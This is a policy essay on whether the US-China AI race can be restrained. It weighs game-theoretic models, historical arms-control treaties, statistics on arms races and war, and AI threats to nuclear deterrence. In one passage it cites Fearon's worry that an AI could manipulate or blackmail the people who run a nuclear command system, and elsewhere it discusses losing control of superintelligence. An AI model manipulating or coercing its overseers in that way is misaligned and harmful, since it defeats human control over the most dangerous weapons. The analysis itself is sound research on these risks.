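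The danger grows if the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. Each state's caution then protects it less, because its rival may be careless, so both cut precautions further. This case seems closer to frontier AI, where a system can do harm without being the most capable.

The leading American and Chinese AI models are months apart, and public releases show each side roughly where the other stands. In a highly decisive contest, being so close and so visible to each other would be the most dangerous combination. If ideas keep spreading as fast as they did between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, the contest is less decisive, and openness should make it safer. Whether rivals should reveal their capabilities to each other therefore depends partly on the disputed question of whether the AI race has a finish line.

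### Whether the danger of AI removes the reason to race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. In a 2023 essay for Time, she compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach it by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that another, Bob, might sprint, so it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than he would. If the ice breaks, they all fall in. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second and how the others respond.

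Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A horse is not worth having just because other cities are rushing to get one. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that racing must be worthwhile because companies and governments are doing it. It does not establish that racing is not worthwhile, which depends on how likely the horses are to hold treasure rather than soldiers.

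Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing defeats itself. Its proponents assume that superintelligence would let its owner overwhelm even a nuclear power. But a rival that believed this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that strong would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Staying ahead of the rival would require very fast progress, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

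The argument is aimed at people who already believe that AI can provide a decisive advantage. Mateusz, a writer at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, doubts that it will do so soon, and points out that the United States did not succeed in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite being far more powerful than its opponents. But an AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to force a rival to submit. If so, racing would still be dangerous but the winner would gain much less, which further weakens the case for it.

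Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state races anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it. The situation becomes a trust dilemma again only if American restraint makes Chinese restraint likely enough.

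The level of risk at which racing stops being worthwhile therefore depends on what the rival would do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) provides the basis for a simple calculation. Let an intact agreement be worth 1, a safe victory 2 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose also that losing is worth 0, and that a state which breaks the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that follows. If p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 2 × (1 − p), or 1.5(1 − p). This equals 1 when p is one third, so **racing stops being worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe passes one third**. If the rival would notice quickly and the cheater's chance of winning were only 50 per cent, cheating would be worth 1 − p, which is less than the value of keeping the agreement if there is any risk of catastrophe.

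If there is no agreement and the rival races regardless, racing gives an even chance of victory and is again worth 1 − p. Stopping is worth 0, whether the rival succeeds or destroys everyone, so racing is the better choice at every risk below 100 per cent.

Tan (2025) derives this result more generally in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In a winner-takes-all contest, the state that deploys first receives πV − (1 − π)D − I, where π is the probability that the AI is safe, V its value, D the cost of catastrophe and I the cost of building it. The state that comes second receives −(1 − π)D, because it suffers the same catastrophe. The term (1 − π)D therefore cancels out when a state compares the two payoffs.

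With π at 50 per cent, V at 100, D at 200 and I at 10, going first is worth −60 and coming second −100. Each state therefore prefers to go first, though both would get 0 if nobody deployed. States will deploy once the AI is worth more than 20, but deployment is not worth its risks until the AI is worth 220. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the cost of catastrophe rises tenfold to 2,000, the lower threshold stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 2,020, so a greater danger widens the region without deterring anyone. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits survives, so the cost of war is still a reason not to strike.

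A state has more reason to race if it trusts its own caution more than its rival's. If it thinks its AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 200, the difference in risk adds 20 to the value of going first. This incentive to hurry grows with the state's fear of catastrophe.

Tan's algebra is sound, but it offers each state only two options: deploy now, or let the rival deploy now at the same level of risk. If the rival would have waited another year for safety research, the two risks differ and no longer cancel out. The result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. In the simple example, suppose instead that losing to a safe AI is worth 0.5 and that the rival, racing alone and under less pressure, has only a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Stopping is then worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Racing is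 worth (1 − p) × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.25(1 − p), where p is the risk of catastrophe if both race. Racing is therefore worse than stopping once p passes 68 per cent, even though the rival never stops.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. It finds that when the perceived downsides of accelerating outweigh the first mover's advantage, states may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan replies that the paper models the choice before a race begins, while his own model covers a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement is largely about which situation the United States and China are in. Since there is little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, it seems premature to treat its acceleration as fixed.

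The choice also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far ahead one rival is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. If the harm is small enough, both states race, and their incentive to do so is strongest when they are nearly level. If it is large enough, both pause, even without a promise from the other. In between, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to win. A joint pause is easier when the prize for winning is smaller or when states doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited now but is growing as more people come to fear losing control of AI.

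All these calculations treat racing as a single decision, but developers can change speed at any time and watch how others respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. Safety research advances steadily, and the firms face a risk of disaster only while the leading model is ahead of that research. In the simplest version, suppose each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they race and by 5 per cent if they keep pace with safety research. Both firms are then better off keeping pace together once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds 5 per cent a year.

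Rivals may keep racing even when both would prefer to pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, and when risk is high, only pacing is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours pacing but never rules out racing. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its newest models for a time can cheat and build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

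## How earlier technological arms races ran and ended

Rivals have slowed or stopped several arms races since 1900, sometimes by treaty and sometimes because one side could no longer afford to compete. Battleships, nuclear missiles and biological weapons are useful comparisons because governments tried a different kind of limit on each: a tonnage ratio, a freeze on launchers and a complete ban.

### Battleships before 1914

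The term "arms race" dates from the naval competition of this period. Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson's *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016) traces it to the House of Commons in 1894, when the Radical MP William Randal Cremer condemned a "mad race of naval expenditures".

Germany began its naval build-up a few years later under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. He wanted a fleet about two-thirds the size of the Royal Navy. Although he did not expect to defeat the British, he thought they would have to make concessions because they could not destroy his fleet without exposing themselves to France and Russia. But Britain imported 58 per cent of the calories its people ate, and its leaders could not risk losing control of the sea to a country that already had one of the strongest armies in Europe.

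In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and whose turbines made it faster than any of them. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard naval reference book, rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. It also weakened Britain's own position, because Britain's long lead in older battleships now counted for much less and Germany could enter the new contest almost level. Britain might not have gained by holding back, since American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships.

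Tirpitz decided to match the British programme in 1905, without consulting the chancellor, the foreign ministry or the treasury. Mahnken and colleagues quote his adviser Admiral Eduard Capelle, who warned in January 1907 that if Germany built any faster it "would be tarred with the stigma of starting an arms race". Despite this warning, Germany raised its rate from three large ships a year to four in March 1908.

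Britain reacted late and then overreacted. In December 1907 the Admiralty planned to slow down shipbuilding, but a year later it asked for at least six battleships of the new type, now known as dreadnoughts. Politicians warned that Germany might have 17 or more by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine. Conservatives campaigned under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government ordered four and then four more.

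By then the race was slowing, mainly because of money and the German army's needs. Germany's national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and its parliament resisted new taxes. Russia was enlarging its army, so Germany shifted spending from ships to soldiers.

Diplomacy achieved less. In 1912 Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war that Germany had not started. Britain refused because it already had superiority and saw no reason to promise neutrality in return. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would cancel five ships if Germany cancelled the three it planned for a year. Germany declined, though in 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 British dreadnoughts to 10 German ones. When war began in 1914, Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships and 9 battlecruisers,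 which were faster but had thinner armour. Germany had 15 dreadnought battleships and 7 battlecruisers.

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". The naval race is weak evidence for this, because it had cooled by 1914 while the competition between the continental armies was speeding up. The naval race did help push Britain towards France and Russia, though. The two battle fleets met in strength only once, at the inconclusive Battle of Jutland in 1916. German submarines, which had mattered little in the race, came much closer to defeating Britain by sinking its merchant ships.

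### The Washington treaty

After the war the United States, Britain and Japan began to compete in battleships with one another. By 1921 the Japanese navy was taking close to a third of the government's budget. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. Five powers signed a treaty the following February. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's largest ships:

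| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **British Empire** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio between the three largest navies was 5:5:3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the signatories agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building any for ten years.

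The treaty had no inspectors, but an extra battleship would have been hard to hide because it took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch. Japan had asked for a ratio of seven tons to every ten American, but Hughes held out for six because American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew Japan would give way.

The treaty's main gap was cruisers, the smaller warships that navies used for scouting and protecting trade. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap their number. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard design, and by 1930 Japan alone had laid down twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to close the gap. France and Italy stayed away, Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to guard its trade routes, and the United States preferred fewer, larger ones.

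The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the number of cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan then built the *Mogami* class, whose ships each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and replaced those guns with ten 8-inch guns per ship after the treaties lapsed. The United States responded by building large cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each.

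The competition also moved into aircraft carriers. The Washington treaty let navies convert some of the hulls they would otherwise have had to scrap, and two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

The treaties split the Japanese navy. Admiral Katō Kanji led a group that regarded the ratio as unsafe and wanted parity with the Americans and British. Their opponents replied that Japan would lose an unlimited race against a much richer country, so the treaty held back the United States more than it did Japan. Events later supported this argument, but it lost politically. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had backed the London treaty, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the next year.

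In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equal ceilings for the largest navies, and when it did not get them it walked out of the next round of talks in January 1936. The following year it began building *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns, and hid the work so well that American intelligence underestimated the guns for years. In 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent, an expansion Japan could not match.

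The limits on battleships held for 14 years without inspection. They lasted while Japanese governments cared more about saving money than about dominating China and the western Pacific. Once that changed, Japan got little that it still wanted from the treaty, and it could legally end it with two years' notice.

### The missile gap and SALT

Fear of how many weapons a rival would build, which had driven the British scare of 1909, returned with nuclear missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Some American forecasts predicted that it would have several hundred such missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". By September 1961 photographs from the first spy satellites had led American intelligence to estimate that the Soviet Union had 10 to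 25 launchers, though it probably had four. The United States already had more intercontinental missiles, as well as missile submarines and a far larger bomber force.

Better information did not stop the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 41 submarines with 16 missiles each. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen most of the build-up, said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. The Soviet Union, then by far the weaker nuclear power, backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and built about 1,500 intercontinental missiles over the next decade.

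By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were evenly matched enough to strike a bargain. That May in Moscow they signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. If neither side could block a retaliatory strike, neither could hope to strike first without being hit back, and neither needed extra missiles to get through the other's defences.

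The other agreement froze missile launchers for five years. The United States kept its 1,054 on land and could have up to 710 on submarines. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 on land and could have up to 950 on submarines. The United States accepted the smaller numbers partly because it had more bombers and a lead in a technology that the agreement did not limit.

American engineers developed the MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that reason, but deployment continued. Satellite images showed how many silos and submarines each side had, but not how many warheads each missile carried, and neither government pushed hard for inspections that could have shown the number.

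The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles. By the late 1970s those 1,046 missiles could carry roughly 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union followed a few years later, putting up to ten warheads on each of its 308 heaviest missiles, which together could carry about 3,000. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I for the United States, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would be like.

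The American stockpile, including short-range weapons, had already peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 12,000 in 1970 to about 40,000 in 1986. MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting, as in the earlier example of missiles with six warheads each. The freeze therefore limited the number of launchers but made the nuclear balance less stable.

The ABM Treaty held better. Missile defences need large radars and launch sites, which are hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the treaty did not permit. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

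Large reductions came only as the Cold War was ending and the Soviet economy was failing. A 1987 treaty eliminated nearly 2,700 medium- and shorter-range missiles. START I, signed in 1991, finally counted warheads as well as launchers and provided for inspectors to check them. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads, and New START, which took effect in 2011, cut the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads.

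New START still had gaps. It counted every bomber as one warhead, though a B-52 could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. It did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had many more than the United States, or the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile that Russia revealed in 2018. President Putin presented those weapons as an answer to American missile defences after the end of the ABM Treaty.

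### After New START

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in decades no agreement limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a possible replacement for the treaty.

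The six months passed without a replacement. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time. Washington preferred a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper in August that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in proposing anything further.

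In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said arms control talks with the US should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Such a statement does not restrict what any of them can build.

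The size of China's arsenal is one reason a new limit is hard to agree on. China had around 600 warheads in 2025, against several thousand each for the United States and Russia. Equal ceilings would either force the two larger powers to cut very deeply or encourage China to build up to their level. A ratio like the one in the Washington treaty would require China to accept a lower rank, as Japan once did.

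Both former parties could also expand quickly. Minuteman III missiles now carry one warhead each, but some could carry up to three again, and the United States has spare warheads in storage. Engineers could load these warheads much faster than build new missiles. A limit on deployed weapons therefore leaves room for breakout (a secret or sudden advance beyond what an agreement allows) if the parties keep the means to reverse their cuts.

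### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stockpile. The weapons had worked in large field trials, but Nixon's advisers thought they added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. The advisers also worried that research on cheap weapons of mass killing would mainly help poorer states acquire them.

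The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans making or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The same germs and equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so the ban had to depend on their purpose. The treaty provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

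The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and helped to administer it while expanding its own weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. The whole programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and may have employed around 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to renounce biological weapons, at first found that explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues visited the city and mapped where the victims had been on one day in April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and animals had died further along the same line.

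Defectors revealed much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme than treaty procedures had. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American officials then pressed Moscow for access, and in 1991 their experts visited several sites, where their hosts obstructed them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued and ordered it to stop. Foreign inspectors have never seen Russia's main military biological laboratories. Negotiators later spent several years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose American companies' secrets.

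The Soviet programme grew after the American one had ended, which does not fit the idea that states mainly react to their rival's weapons. Some Soviet officials later said they had assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. If so, giving up the weapons did not reassure Moscow, because it had no way to confirm that the Americans had done so.

The United States could tolerate being wrong about Soviet compliance because its nuclear forces still deterred an attack. Cheating therefore harmed it much less than it would have in a contest over nuclear weapons. Jervis's point that a state can risk restraint if it can survive being exploited explains this case well. By the same reasoning, the convention is a poor precedent for a technology in which a secret lead might be decisive.

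### Whether arms races lead to war

Political scientists have tried to use statistics to test Grey's claim about armaments and war. Most of the early studies examined militarised disputes, in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses force, and tested whether a dispute was more likely to become a war if an arms race came before it. An older tally by Richardson gave little reason to expect this. He found that historians had mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some.

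In 1979 Wallace reported that disputes almost always ended in war if they followed an arms race, and almost never did otherwise. Critics pointed out that he had split each world war into many pairs of countries, so a few large wars supplied most of his evidence. His measure could also count a build-up by one side as a race, and other scholars could not reproduce it. In 1983 Paul Diehl applied a stricter measure and found only a small difference, which could easily have arisen by chance.

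Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining the rival measures with the rival lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive link, and it survived when she left out the most controversial pairs from the world wars. The table includes her result for disputes between major states, using Diehl's measure:

| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
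|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races and war were unrelated, a difference as large as Sample's would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. Even so, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. Rates of war were similar in a newer set of 2,324 confrontations between rival states, at 21 per cent after a build-up by both sides and 8 per cent otherwise.

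All these comparisons begin with a dispute, which biases them by leaving out any arms race that deterred two states from confronting each other at all. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this bias by identifying arms races among long-standing rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence.

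It is harder to show that arms races cause war, because hostility between rivals could lead to both. A hypothetical example with 200 pairs of rivals, in which arms races have no effect on war, illustrates the problem. Of the 100 most hostile pairs, 80 race, and each pair has a 30 per cent chance of war whether it races or not. Of the other 100, 10 race, and each pair has a 5 per cent chance. On average, 27 per cent of the racing pairs would go to war, compared with about 10 per cent of the rest. Sample's figures are similar, so they do not by themselves show that arms races cause war.

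Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, raised this objection to Sample's study and asked for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues responded with a statistical model that separates the causes of disputes from the causes of war, and the link remained. Such a model can correct only for the kinds of hostility recorded in its data. It can't measure two governments' private expectations of each other, which probably matter most.

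In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, Sample (2002) examined minor states as well as major ones. Build-ups by both sides made escalation more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor states, but not between a major state and a minor one. Disputes over territory were especially likely to escalate. Among major states after the Second World War, however, she found no pattern of escalation. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible explanation, but major states have fought each other too rarely since 1945 to establish the cause with much confidence from the data.

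Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years and found a slight benefit from arming. They found no increase in conflict in the first few years after military spending rose, and a 12 per cent increase in spending was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. For a country with a 26 per cent chance of being in a conflict in a given year, that would be a fall to about 25.5 per cent. The risk fell in democracies and rose slightly in autocracies.

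Most of the conflicts in those data were civil wars, and the study measures spending rather than races. For pairs of countries, Benmelech and Monteiro added the two budgets together, so the total could rise even if only one side was arming. They found no significant effect on direct conflict. The effect appeared only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country backing the other's enemies, and it rested on 61 conflicts. Their result is a good reason not to assume that every military build-up is dangerous, but it does not overturn the findings on mutual build-ups.

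Together, the studies support treating an arms race as a warning sign and give some reason to think it adds to the danger. They are less informative about AI because they measure arms races by military budgets and personnel, which would leave out the private money behind most frontier models.

### What rivals counted and what they built instead

The limits that held best covered large objects that outsiders could count. Attachés could see battleships in a dockyard, and satellites could photograph silos and radars. The ban on biological weapons covered materials that looked the same as those in a vaccine factory, and the Soviet Union evaded it for nearly twenty years. Even counting large objects depended partly on the owner's cooperation, since Japan was able to hide the battleship *Yamato*.

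Rivals usually accepted limits when they were roughly level or short of money. In 1962 a freeze on missiles would have locked in a large American lead, so Moscow had every reason to refuse it. By 1972 a freeze no longer had that effect. In 1922 the United States could have outbuilt every other navy, but Congress did not want to pay for it and Japan could not afford to try. Germany scaled back its naval challenge before 1914 without signing an agreement. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is the exception, because the United States was in a strong position and had decided it did not need them.

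This is awkward for AI, where the United States is ahead of China and neither is close to running out of money. China could reasonably suspect that a freeze was meant to keep it behind, and the United States would have to give up the chance to extend its lead. An unequal ratio can work for a while, but resentment of it helped Katō's faction turn Japan against the naval treaties.

Every numerical limit also moved competition to weapons it did not cover. A limit can still be useful if the replacement is less dangerous than what the treaty stopped. The Washington treaty shifted competition from battleships to cruisers, which cost much less and could not fight battleships on equal terms, so it still saved money and reduced the most threatening kind of ship. SALT I had a worse result because it shifted competition from launchers to warheads, and the added warheads made a surprise attack more attractive.

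A limit on the computing power used to train AI models would face the same problem. Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide, but developers could respond to the limit by training more efficiently or by using more computing power when a model runs, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. Negotiators would have to work out which of these substitutes could be as dangerous as a larger training run, and whether outsiders could measure them.

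## Whether rapid AI progress could weaken nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the main reason a lead in AI might not let one great power dominate another. In an interview with Rodriguez, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued that AI can bring only limited dominance as long as nuclear states keep a secure second-strike capability. If AI enabled a state to disarm a nuclear rival, or if the state's leaders merely believed it did, they would have more to gain from winning the race, and the race would be more dangerous.

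A nuclear balance has crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first, even if war looks likely. It has arms race stability when neither side gains by building more weapons. A balance can have one without the other. Two states with well-hidden submarines have little reason to strike first, but if one of them starts building missile defences, the other has reason to build more missiles to get through them.

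### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most light, which leaves sound as the main way to detect them. AI could make detection easier by picking out faint engine noise or combining weak signals from many sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that a state might become less confident in its ability to retaliate if a rival could reliably locate its submerged submarines.

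Suppose a state has five missile submarines at sea, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability p. If each search succeeds or fails independently, at least one boat survives with probability 1 − p⁵, which is 97 per cent when p is 0.5 and 41 per cent when p is 0.9. But a single breakthrough, such as a new way to detect a submarine's wake, might reveal all five together. If it has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one boat survives is 10 per cent.

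Doubling the fleet to ten boats would raise the 41 per cent to 65 per cent, but it would not help against a breakthrough that reveals every boat. In that case, adding a different kind of weapon would help: if the state also had land-based mobile missiles with an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, its chance of being able to retaliate would rise from 10 to 55 per cent.

Even an uncertain threat of retaliation can deter. Tan gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike when waiting is safe:

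V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the strike itself. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, the submarine example gives these results:

| Attacker's chance of finding the boats | Chance that at least one survives | Prize needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for each, independently | 97% | 31,320 |
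| 90% for each, independently | 41% | 710 |
| 90% for all five together | 10% | 122 |

In the middle case, the attacker would still have to value victory at 71 per cent of the damage it would suffer from retaliation. Deterrence can therefore survive when much of the fleet is exposed, but a breakthrough that reveals the whole fleet would weaken it badly.

There is little sign of such a breakthrough yet. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offers a real but incremental improvement in detection. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. Underwater drones could carry more sensors, but Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater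 arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physics limits the range, speed and volume of communication with them.

Sanchez's reassurance applies to submarines that are hard to find today, and analysts generally consider China's noisier than America's. Drones could also matter more in confined waters. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) warned that China could take the lead in fielding new undersea systems, which would challenge the US Navy most in narrow areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

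AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. This claim is compatible with Sanchez's finding, which concerns the near term, but it is much harder to test because it depends on inventions that nobody has made.

Missiles on trucks are easier to see than submarines, but their movement makes them hard to target. An hour after a satellite spots it, a launcher travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. Cutting the delay between sighting and strike to half an hour reduces the area to about 2,000 square kilometres. Faster image processing could therefore make mobile missiles much more vulnerable, though forests, tunnels and decoys would still help hide them.

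An attacker might be able to threaten nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that widespread sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons could together put mobile nuclear forces at risk. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields that housed long-range bombers. The attack left Russia's missiles and submarines intact, but it showed that cheap conventional weapons can reach part of a nuclear force.

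### Better missile defence

A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack can still make a first strike more tempting. The blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that such a defence lets an attacker tolerate an imperfect strike. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and its rival can intercept 80 per cent of those launched at it. If the state fires all of them, 40 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of them, ten remain and two get through.

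AI might improve such a defence by tracking missiles faster and telling warheads from decoys. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that a near-perfect defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, cheap decoys multiply the objects to track, and nobody can test the whole system against a full-scale attack. Attackers can also bypass the defence with weapons such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

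Even defences that work poorly can upset arms race stability, because a rival has to start preparing years before it knows how good they will be. Fearon suggests that a state facing very good defences might respond by smuggling small nuclear devices into the defender's country and hiding them there. This could preserve its ability to retaliate, but the discovery of one device could start a crisis.

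### Attacks on command systems

A state could neutralise a rival's missiles without destroying them if it could stop the launch order from reaching them. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, as Anthropic's Mythos did in OpenBSD. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and its January 2026 operation against Venezuela. Neither operation targeted the command system of a nuclear-armed state, which would be much harder to attack.

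Fearon proposes keeping these systems off outside networks and using printed tables of random codes for messages that must be sent by radio. He adds that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Isolation does not provide complete protection, as the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no direct internet connection. Fearon concedes that he has no good answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who run a command system, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the worst problem in that case.

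The effect on crisis stability depends on what each side knows. Fearon thinks that if both sides suspect intruders in their networks, both may be more reluctant to start a complicated operation that could fail. But Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing its systems were compromised, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. The intruder cannot easily correct the victim's mistake, because revealing its access would let the victim close it.

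### Less time for people to decide

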